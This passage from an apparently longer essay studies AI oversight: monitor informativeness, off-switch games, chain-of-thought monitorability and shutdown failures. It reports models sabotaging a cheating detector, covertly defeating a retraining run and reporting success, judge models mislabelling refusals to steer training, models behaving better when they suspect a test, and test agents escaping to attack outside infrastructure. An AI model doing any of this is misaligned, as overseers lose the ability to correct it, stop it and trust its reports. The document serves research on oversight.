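A flag helps an overseer only if it changes how likely harm is. In the worked example of the chain from conduct to effect, one act in a hundred was harmful, and the working monitor flagged 90% of harmful acts and 5% of harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged act is harmful:

P(harm | flag) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0090 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%.

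Most flags are false alarms, but each one raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 15%. The random monitor from the same example raises as many alerts, but they leave the probability at 1%. Over 10,000 acts, the two monitors compare as follows.

| | Working monitor | Random monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 585 | 585 |
| Harmful acts among the flagged | 90 | about 6 |
| Harmful acts among the unflagged | 10 | about 94 |
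| Probability of harm after a flag | 15% | 1% |
| Probability of harm after no flag | 0.1% | 1% |

An auditor who counts alerts sees only the top row. To fill in the other rows, somebody has to identify the harmful acts independently of the monitor, for instance by planting known errors.

### Comparing two signals

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out a way to compare signals without knowing how common harm is. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, apply it to what a person can see of an AI assistant's work. One signal is at most as informative as another if somebody could generate it from the other without knowing the true state of the world. In symbols, let P(· | s) be the distribution of the first signal in state s, and P̂(· | s) the distribution of the second. Then P̂ is at most as informative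 as P if there is a procedure F, possibly involving chance, such that in every state s

if X ~ P(· | s), then F(X) ~ P̂(· | s).

Anyone who has the working monitor can imitate the random one by ignoring its flags and flagging acts at random. The reverse is impossible, because the random monitor flags harmful and harmless acts at the same rate.

This gives a test for whether a repair lost information. The wholesale firm's monitor used to record a full description of every order and now records only how many orders the agent placed and how quickly. An engineer could calculate the new record from the old one but not the old one from the new, so the repair lost information about the orders. The engineer can establish this without first deciding what a harmful order looks like. The test doesn't show whether the loss matters, because a repair that dropped only the suppliers' fax numbers would also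 lose information but would probably leave the monitor just as informative about whether an order made sense.

Some signals cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose a quieter monitor flags 60% of harmful acts and 1% of harmless ones. No procedure can turn either monitor's output into the other's. Over 10,000 acts, the original catches 30 more harmful acts and raises 396 more false alarms. If the overseer stops every flagged act, the original is better only when a harmful act is more than about 13 times as bad as a needless stop (396 / 30 = 13.2).

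Blackwell proved that a more informative signal is at least as good for every decision. When neither signal is more informative in this sense, which one is better depends on the stakes. The chain formula uses the difference in flag rates, which doesn't account for the stakes, so it ranks the original monitor higher, by 85 points to 59, even for a firm that can't tolerate needless stops.

### How a running monitor loses information

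In the simplest case, the monitor's signal is unrelated to the conduct in question, as with the firm's order counts. A report can also be relevant and accurate but omit the fact that matters. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models scored about the same as their predecessor on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A reader of such a report can't tell whether the model finished the work as asked or quietly did it some other way. The result shows that information was lost, but it doesn't show that the models meant to hide anything. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which fits a careless reporting habit at least as well as a plan to conceal the obstacles.

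When a monitor raises more false alarms, an overseer with limited time finds fewer harmful acts. Suppose the firm's duty manager has time to investigate 100 flags for every 10,000 acts. With the working monitor, a random 100 flags include about 15 harmful acts. After an upgrade, the monitor flags 30% of harmless acts instead of 5%. The number of flags rises from 585 to 3,060, and a random 100 now include about 3 harmful acts. The monitor still flags 90% of harmful acts, so a test of its detection rate would show no change.

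Blackwell's comparison doesn't cover every problem with volume. If an agent stopped summarising its work and sent the manager every raw record, the manager would have a more informative signal in Blackwell's sense, because a patient reader could write the summary from the records. The comparison measures what a reader with unlimited time could learn. (An overseer can also stop reading signals that are both good and few, which is a problem with the overseer and not with the monitor.)

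Tests are less informative when the agent recognises them. An agent might misbehave in 20% of the situations where it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of tests. An agent that misbehaves 2% of the time everywhere would produce the same result, so the testers couldn't tell the two apart, even though the first misbehaves ten times as often in ordinary use.

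Real models do reason about being tested. OpenAI's researchers use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the task's story. They found that it increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but a model has to do it to evade a monitor on purpose. The researchers warned that it may not stay visible in what the model writes. In November 2026, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitors that read its reasoning.

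Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 forms when it appears to suspect a test, and its rate of blackmail in a simulated office rose from 0% to about 7%. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a caveat to its own experiments. The increase suggests that the original 0% was partly due to the model's suspicion that it was being tested. It doesn't show that the model was trying to mislead its testers, because a model could behave better under observation without intending to deceive anyone.

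### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

Emmons and colleagues show that an agent may choose to leave its overseer less informed even when its aims are good. They study a game in which a human and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but only the human knows what that outcome is, and each sees only part of the world. An action interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward while giving the human a more informative signal.

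Such an assistant often has good reason to be open. In one example, it tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the attempt succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging back on, even though the log will sometimes show that the installation failed. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

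An assistant that does have private information may need to hide something from the human. Suppose the human asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which of them will work with the rest of the system. It can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best option is to remove every version that won't work, so that the human picks one that will. Every optimal solution to this game requires the assistant to hide something. This reason for hiding things disappears if the assistant can freely tell the human what it knows, but Emmons and colleagues doubt that this holds in most real cases, because messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

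An assistant can also interfere to learn what the human wants. In their example, a human choosing between two computers has a strong preference about one feature and a weak preference about another. The computers are the same on the first feature, so without interference the human's choice reveals only the weak preference. If the assistant makes one computer look different on the first feature, the choice reveals the strong preference, which the assistant can later use on the human's behalf. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it and the human can communicate freely with each other.

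The last incentive comes from human error. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which reveals the exact values, or a short summary, which reveals only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the person makes more mistakes when the options seem closer in value, choosing each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its expected value. The average results are then

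summary: 4 × e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93, and

manual: ½ × [1 × e / (e + 1)] + ½ × [7 × e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1)] ≈ 3.86.

The person picks the better setting about 98% of the time with the summary and 87% of the time with the manual. The manual does worse because it sometimes shows that the choice hardly matters, and the person then chooses carelessly. The difference in value is small and depends on this particular model of error, but it gives some support for cutting long reports down to a page.

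These results seem to contradict a basic theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of its separate actions. Shortening a list takes information away from a human who knows nothing about how the assistant shortened it, but if the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the list reveals which versions are compatible. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference when it is judged this way. The theorem assumes the human plays the best possible response, so it doesn't remove the incentives to interfere that come from naive choices or human error.

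Suppose the agent at the wholesale firm leaves routine orders off the duty manager's list. A manager who knows the exact rule can infer that a missing order met it, but if the manager doesn't know the rule, or the agent has changed it, the manager can't tell why the order is missing. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes with what the human observes, which is why they avoid the word "deception". But an overseer who fully knew an agent's policy would have much less need of a monitor. Their result is therefore reassuring about filters that people have written down and can check, but much less so about filters that the agent designs for itself.

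They also ran a simulation in which choosing the best of several products required combining what the human could see with what the assistant could see. Hiding a product conveyed some of the assistant's knowledge to the human but destroyed some of the human's own. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide things. An agent that has run a firm's systems for two years has a great deal of private information.

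### When an assistant acts without waiting

Missing information can also lead an assistant to bypass its overseer. In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an assistant that is unsure what a human wants always does well to let the human decide whether to switch it off. That result assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, the assistant can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off.

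Their main example concerns deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code that is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

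If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so the human switches the assistant off. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 on average, so the human lets it run. The average payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits for the human only when the code is modern. When asked about modern code, the human stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. So an assistant that wants only what the human wants acts half the time without giving the human a chance to use the off-switch.

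This happens because the human doesn't know which type of code the assistant has. If the assistant could tell the human, it could always wait, and the human would run only compatible code. The average would then be (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without any loss.

Partial improvements to oversight can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always waits, for an average payoff of 1. When the human sees the full number, the average rises to 4/3, but the assistant now acts at once on one of the two types of code. Allowing the assistant a few more messages can also make it defer less. If a firm improved its monitor and then saw fewer requests for approval, it could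 not tell from this alone whether oversight had become better or worse.

Garber and colleagues assume that both parties want the same thing, that asking the human doesn't lower the payoff, that the human is rational, that they play a single round, and that both know the rules of the game. These assumptions exclude an agent that prefers weak oversight, a duty manager who is tired of requests, and a monitor that deteriorates over two years of repairs. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise. They also warn that the shared payoff may not capture everything the human cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff may not be desirable. A firm might accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 to keep control of the decision. The model therefore shows that bypassing an overseer doesn't prove bad aims, but it doesn't show how common bad aims are.

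### How much written reasoning reveals

For many current models, the most informative monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. An earlier OpenAI experiment with o3-mini found that this could catch far more cheating on coding tasks than watching actions and outputs alone, even when a weaker model did the reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The reasoning is most valuable when the actions look innocent, but *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reported research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

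A training accident at Google showed how quickly this signal can deteriorate. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

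- the features of solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common,
- words about shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, and
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An overseer who counted mentions would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it was growing. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

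Reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut scored higher, so the model could learn to leave shortcuts out without any intent to hide them. The overseer loses the information either way, and Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Even without penalties, a model's reasoning can reveal less because the model can solve the problem without writing anything down, or because it can control what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured both abilities. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning when their base model had a lower perplexity (it predicted text better) and when developers made certain changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls these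 measurements imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) gathers evidence that perplexity and the ability to work without written reasoning are strongly correlated, and calls on every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. If the correlation holds, ordinary progress in pretraining makes a chain-of-thought monitor less informative even when no one changes the monitor. It would keep running, but more of the model's work would happen outside the transcripts.

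OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already be an example. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. It also notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

The evidence on control is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a benchmark for this control and found that leading reasoning models had little of it. A model that can't shape its reasoning when asked to will probably also struggle to shape it for a monitor. However, Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, stronger than any current model's, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. People were therefore reading its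 reasoning without knowing how far the model could shape it.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model's reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero for a monitor that flags at random. No monitor provides the reward, so the training doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing through compression, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, reasoning can reveal a lot about what a model will output but little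 about why, which an overseer sometimes needs to know.

### Sabotaged tools and altered records

A model can also weaken a monitor while building it. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment in which they used documents or prompts to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat. They then trained it on a selection of the company's real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

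This is stronger evidence of intent than the Gemini run, because the researchers classed the attempts as deliberate and the sabotage served no purpose in the task. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted when it acted as an agent, so a firm that tested it only in conversation would have passed it. The result may not generalize. When others repeated the experiment with open models, the models consistently learned to cheat, but wider misalignment, including attempts to disrupt a monitor, appeared only in some models and runs.

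Lynch and colleagues used simulated workplaces to look for similar behaviour in released models. In one, a research team plans a training run to remove a model's representations of its own inner states. The agent in charge of the run has objected and lost the argument. In 11 of 20 trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made sure that the intended change had no effect and presented the result as genuine. In another 8, it interfered but told the team. In the transcript described most fully, the logs showed a completed run and the agent reported success in its summary. The agent admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved settings.

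The model's written reasoning in that transcript leaves little doubt about its intent, since it rejected open resistance because the team would notice and start again. Covert sabotage was rare among the other models. Kimi K2.6 did it in one of 20 runs, and ten others did not do it in any of their 200 runs combined. Several of those ten interfered openly, for example by putting the run on hold in up to 13 of 20 runs. Their overseers lost some control of the task but still knew what had happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked more often than any other model that the scenario might be a test, in 12 of 20 runs, so it might behave differently in a real workplace. Dragan and Popa report that in Google's own tests a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, did not sabotage safety monitoring even in situations designed to tempt it.

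In another simulation, the founder of a failing company asks the agent to tidy up its files, which record a suspicious payment of $35,000 to the founder. Lynch and colleagues counted how often each model altered a lasting company record in a way that could hide evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These changes left less information in the records for the company's lawyer and investors, who were overseeing the founder. But the models were following the founder's requests, and in the main GPT-5.5 transcript the model never remarked that it was helping to conceal fraud. In most of these cases, obedience to the wrong person explains the damage better than any aim to weaken oversight.

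The clearest evidence that this is deliberate comes from models acting as monitors. Developers increasingly use one model to label another's conduct, and Lynch and colleagues tested whether the labels depend on what people will do with them. They collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. A judge model only had to label whether the Claude model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

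They then changed one sentence of the judge's prompt. In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behaviour, so a truthful label would discourage refusals. In the reversed version, developers would instead train future models out of the behaviour in transcripts labelled "compliant". For Claude Mythos Preview, each row of the table covers 90 judgements.

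| Prompt given to the judge | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Truthful label would discourage refusals | 85.6% |
| No stated consequence | 27.8% |
| Truthful label would not discourage refusals | 16.7% |
| Truthful label would discourage refusals, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% |
| Truthful label would discourage refusals, with an option to decline | 4.4% |

The transcripts were the same each time, so the change in the prompt must have caused the change in the labels. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the researchers reversed the consequence. A careless or confused judge would have no reason to err so much more often in one direction. Some judges also wrote in their reasoning that the model had refused, then gave the opposite label because of the consequences of the correct one.

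Every Claude judge returned a correctly formatted label in at least 88.9% of standard calls, so checking whether the judge was producing labels would not have revealed a problem. A stricter definition reduced the errors, but partly by making judges refuse. Mythos Preview gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls under that definition. A refusal is much less damaging than a confident wrong answer because an overseer can see it. Even with an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time.

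Judges from other developers made far fewer errors in the standard version, between 1.1% and 14.4%. This doesn't show that they are more reliable in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend and didn't search equally hard for subjects that might sway the other judges. They also found all their scenarios by looking for failures, so the rates are poor estimates for ordinary use.

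The pattern also appeared in longer tasks. When a model had to conduct a whole audit and then label the conduct it saw, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in 10 of 10 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, while GPT-5.4 made no errors. With the consequence reversed, the three models made no errors across 30 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 accurately described the refusal in its report but then labelled it compliant. A system that collected only the labels would have recorded that refusal as compliance.

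Lynch and colleagues point out that an agent's sabotage and a judge's mislabelling could occur in the same system. If the judge shared the agent's objection to a task, it might clear the transcript that showed the sabotage, and the people relying on the judge would receive no alert. They observed the two failures mostly in models from different developers and did not test them together.

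## Off-switches that overseers cannot afford or manage to use

An overseer who learns of harmful conduct in time may still be unable to stop it, even if the off-switch passes every test. Shutting the system down may do more harm than letting it run. The shutdown may take effect only after the damage is done, or halt only one of the programs responsible. The person who notices the problem may lack the skill to shut the system down safely, or the authority to do it at all.

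### When stopping costs more than the harm

Suppose the wholesale firm's duty manager expects the agent to lose the firm 50 if it carries on. In the first year, an outage would cost 5, because the people who used to book the lorries still work there and can take over by lunchtime. A few years later, they have left, nobody else knows the suppliers, and an outage would cost 200.

| | Outage costs 5 | Outage costs 200 |
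|---|---|---|
| Expected result of continuing | −50 | −50 |
| Expected result of stopping | −5 | −200 |
| Vigilant overseer | Must stop the agent | May leave it on |
| Agent shuts down if asked | Yes | Yes |
| What the firm ends up with | −5 | −50 |

In the second case, the manager is right to leave the agent on and still counts as vigilant, and the agent is still obedient. The problem can show up only as a failure of caution, the condition that shutdown leaves people no worse off than a neutral baseline.

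Strictly, caution fails in both columns, since −5 is also below zero. But Carey and Everitt let the zero point move to whatever level people require. If the firm accepts up to 10 of disruption, stopping satisfies caution when the disruption is 5 but not when it is 200. The guarantee is then weaker, because an agent that meets all three conditions leaves the firm no worse than −10 on average, instead of no worse than 0.

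Requiring non-obstruction doesn't rule out indispensable agents. A non-obstructive agent leaves the human at least as well off as shutting it down would, even if the human's wishes change. Carey and Everitt prove (Theorem 14) that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance together, as long as the changes in wishes don't undermine vigilance. The indispensable agent passes because the human's outcome is −50 with it running and −200 if it is shut down. A worse outage would make the test even easier to pass.

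The outage cost also sets how much expected harm a rational overseer will tolerate. With an outage cost of 5, the manager has a reason to stop the agent once its expected harm exceeds 5, but with a cost of 200, the expected harm must be forty times as high before the manager has a reason to act.

The agent's losses and the cost of stopping it have to be compared over the same period. If the agent loses 50 every month and an outage would cost 200 once, stopping is cheaper for any firm that would otherwise run the agent for more than four months. A manager who compares one month's loss with the cost of the whole outage will never stop the agent. That manager is not vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, because their calculation includes the agent's future conduct.

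A firm can drift into this position for sound commercial reasons. If an agent failure would cost the firm 50, keeping people who can do the work by hand might save 45 of that. With one such failure every fifty years, this fallback is worth 0.9 a year to the firm, and a manager who pays more for it looks wasteful. If the fallback would also save the firm's suppliers 500 each time, it is worth 10.9 a year in total, but the firm still has no commercial reason to pay more than 0.9.

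Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, proposes that the law should require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going when an AI system stops, and finds that neither existing continuity rules nor AI laws do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem for whole societies, in which an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it but lack any workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures would make stopping less disruptive. Both works argue from how organisations behave, and neither measures how fast people lose the ability to do the work by hand.

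### Stops that come too late

In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The owner can stop the agent, but reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. In another, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, and capacity takes days to return. A real shutdown, with no AI involved, occurred in September 2026, when a cyanobacteria bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

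A faster switch would not help much in either scenario. Perez suggests delaying the effects instead. For example, a bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a computer could keep deleted files recoverable for a while. The delay gives the overseer time to act, but it also slows every harmless transfer, so Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

A developer that waits for proof that a system is dangerously capable may also act too late, because by then the system may be able to prevent its own shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving the system the goal of being shut down and making that goal hard to reach. A system too weak to reach it would do useful work, its secondary goal, while one strong enough to defeat its restraints would switch itself off.

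Conitzer warns that the system might first release other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off, or might delay its shutdown and do something harmful in the meantime. His remedy also does nothing about the harm an outage would cause. If such a system ran a water supply, shutting itself down would cut off the water.

### Stops that reach only part of the system

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way to communicate with each other and reached the open internet. According to Perez, 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it couldn't switch off the agents because it didn't know who operated them. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Perez argues that control over an agent is typically divided among its developer, the firm that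 uses it and the companies that host it, each of which can stop only part of it.

An agent can also reduce the reach of its own switch simply because it has no reason to preserve it. Soares and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 6, for an agent whose designers tried to make it indifferent to its shutdown button. The design scores the agent in one of two ways. If nobody presses the button, the score measures how well the agent did its normal task. If somebody presses it, the score measures how well the agent shut down, plus a correction. Write v_N(a) for the normal score the agent expects after a first action a if nobody presses the button, and v_S(a) for the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. The correction is

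f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a).

Its purpose is to make the agent expect the same total either way, so that it has no motive to cause or prevent a press. After a press, the agent expects

v_S(a) + f(a) = v_N(a).

Because the shutdown score has cancelled out, the agent chooses its first action by v_N alone. It prefers whichever action is better for the normal task, however small the advantage and however much that action damages its ability to shut down.

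Invented numbers show this for the agent that writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery. Software that ignores the shutdown button is worth 100 to the project. Software that obeys it takes slightly longer to write and is worth 99.99. If somebody presses the button, machinery that halts scores 0 and machinery that keeps going scores −1,000,000. After a press, the agent's totals are

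- with software that obeys the button: 0 + (99.99 − 0) = 99.99
- with software that ignores it: −1,000,000 + (100 + 1,000,000) = 100.

The agent leaves out the halt command to save 0.01, because the correction fully compensates it for damaging its own off-switch.

Carey and Everitt discuss a later design, causal indifference, that fixes this fault. The agent prepares both for receiving a shutdown request and for not receiving one, as if its own behavior could not affect which happens, so it avoids creating subagents that ignore the request. But their results for both designs assume that the agent is cautious, and neither design, as they set it out, gives the agent a reason to limit the disruption an outage causes.

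The theorem shows that an agent can have no wish to resist its off-switch and still fail to maintain it. Anyone who wants the switch to reach new subsystems therefore has to give the agent a reason to spend resources on extending it. The theorem doesn't predict what today's language-model agents would do on a building site, because they don't maximise a formula like this one.

### Skill and authority

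In another of Perez's scenarios, a connected oven overheats under an agent's control, and the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The child could still press a red button on the oven. Perez would require a manual control that anyone present can use without credentials or technical knowledge.

People also have to know about the control. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a Boston-area station for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use these buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents aren't enough to show that the campaign made the difference. An AI agent, like an escalator, can have a working off-switch that nobody thinks to use.

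Easy access to an off-switch is dangerous when stopping safely takes skill. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent, so US law reserves emergency shutdown for qualified operators. But the worker who first notices the danger may not be qualified. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one.

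An agent that stops for anyone is also unsafe. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that halts them in a safe state. Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify who may order the halt or on what evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

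Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system by having two language models classify 1,213 incidents from a public database, and personally settled many of the models' disagreements. In 972 incidents (about 80%), nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm. In 340 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126) was missing.

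For autonomous systems, by contrast, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Most of these were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so the figure is weak evidence about agents like the wholesale firm's. The database records harms that happened, so it misses many that someone quietly prevented. The share of cases where authority was missing depends heavily on Perez's rule of counting harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The classification doesn't separate overseers who couldn't afford to use an available stop from those who didn't want to.

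### What counts as shutting down

Shutting down a program that runs on one computer and has done little in the outside world can mean saving its state and turning off the power. Soares and colleagues ask what shutdown should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. If the agent drops control of its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. Requiring it to dispose of dangerous materials first gives it another task, which it might carry out in a way nobody wanted.

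Carey and Everitt add that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off a system that has passed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. Ideally, they write, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. These aims can conflict, because the agent has to keep influencing the world while it hands over control.

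Suppose when the duty manager presses the switch, the wholesale firm's agent has lorries on the road, a wage payment scheduled for Friday and a ruinous order that a supplier has already accepted. Cancelling everything the agent has set in motion would stop the wages, but the ruinous order will still arrive next week if nothing is cancelled. Somebody has to decide which outstanding tasks to keep, and the only full list of them may be in the agent's records.

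Machinery engineers handle a simpler version of this problem by defining different kinds of stop. One cuts the power immediately, and another brings the machine to rest under control before cutting it. The same distinction would help with AI agents. Suppose an abrupt stop costs the firm 200, while an orderly handover takes eight hours and costs 5 plus whatever the agent loses during those hours. If the agent is over-ordering stock and losing 2 an hour, the handover costs 5 + 16 = 21 and is much better. If a criminal has taken control of the agent and it is losing 50 an hour, the handover costs 5 + 400 = 405, so the firm should stop the agent abruptly.

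The firm therefore needs both kinds of stop. A checklist that records only "the switch works" doesn't show which one the auditor tested. The cheap stop may also depend on cooperation from the agent being stopped.

### Several agents under one overseer

Firms increasingly use several agents at once. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether agents that would each defer to a human when alone still do so together. As in the single-agent game, each agent can act immediately, wait for the human to decide or switch itself off. The human knows what each action is worth but sometimes chooses badly, especially when the options are close in value.

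A lone agent weighs the human's knowledge against the human's mistakes. If its belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is, it waits exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

When σ and β are both 1, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range it is confident enough to decide by itself.

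Any number of agents that would each wait when alone also wait together if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the separate values. Small departures from that sum can change the result. Suppose there are two agents, and acting together adds a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 would wait when alone. If it believes the other agent will act, its own action adds 0.55, which exceeds the limit for waiting.

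In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split a budget, and the result is worth 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table lists each agent's expected value, with agent 1's first.

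| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With the other agent off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it prefers to wait. When both are running, agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from launching, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Both have overridden the manager, and each expects a worse result than if both had waited. Each launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

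A firm that tested these agents one at a time would find that both respected the switch. But some of the margins are tiny, and the result is theoretical, with no experiments on real agents to support it. In the model, the agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and don't revise their beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication might help agents coordinate on waiting, though it might also let them mislead each other. They also show that waiting would never do worse if the agents were certain of the values and the human made no mistakes, so better-informed overseers would help, as well as better agents.

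### Withdrawals in practice

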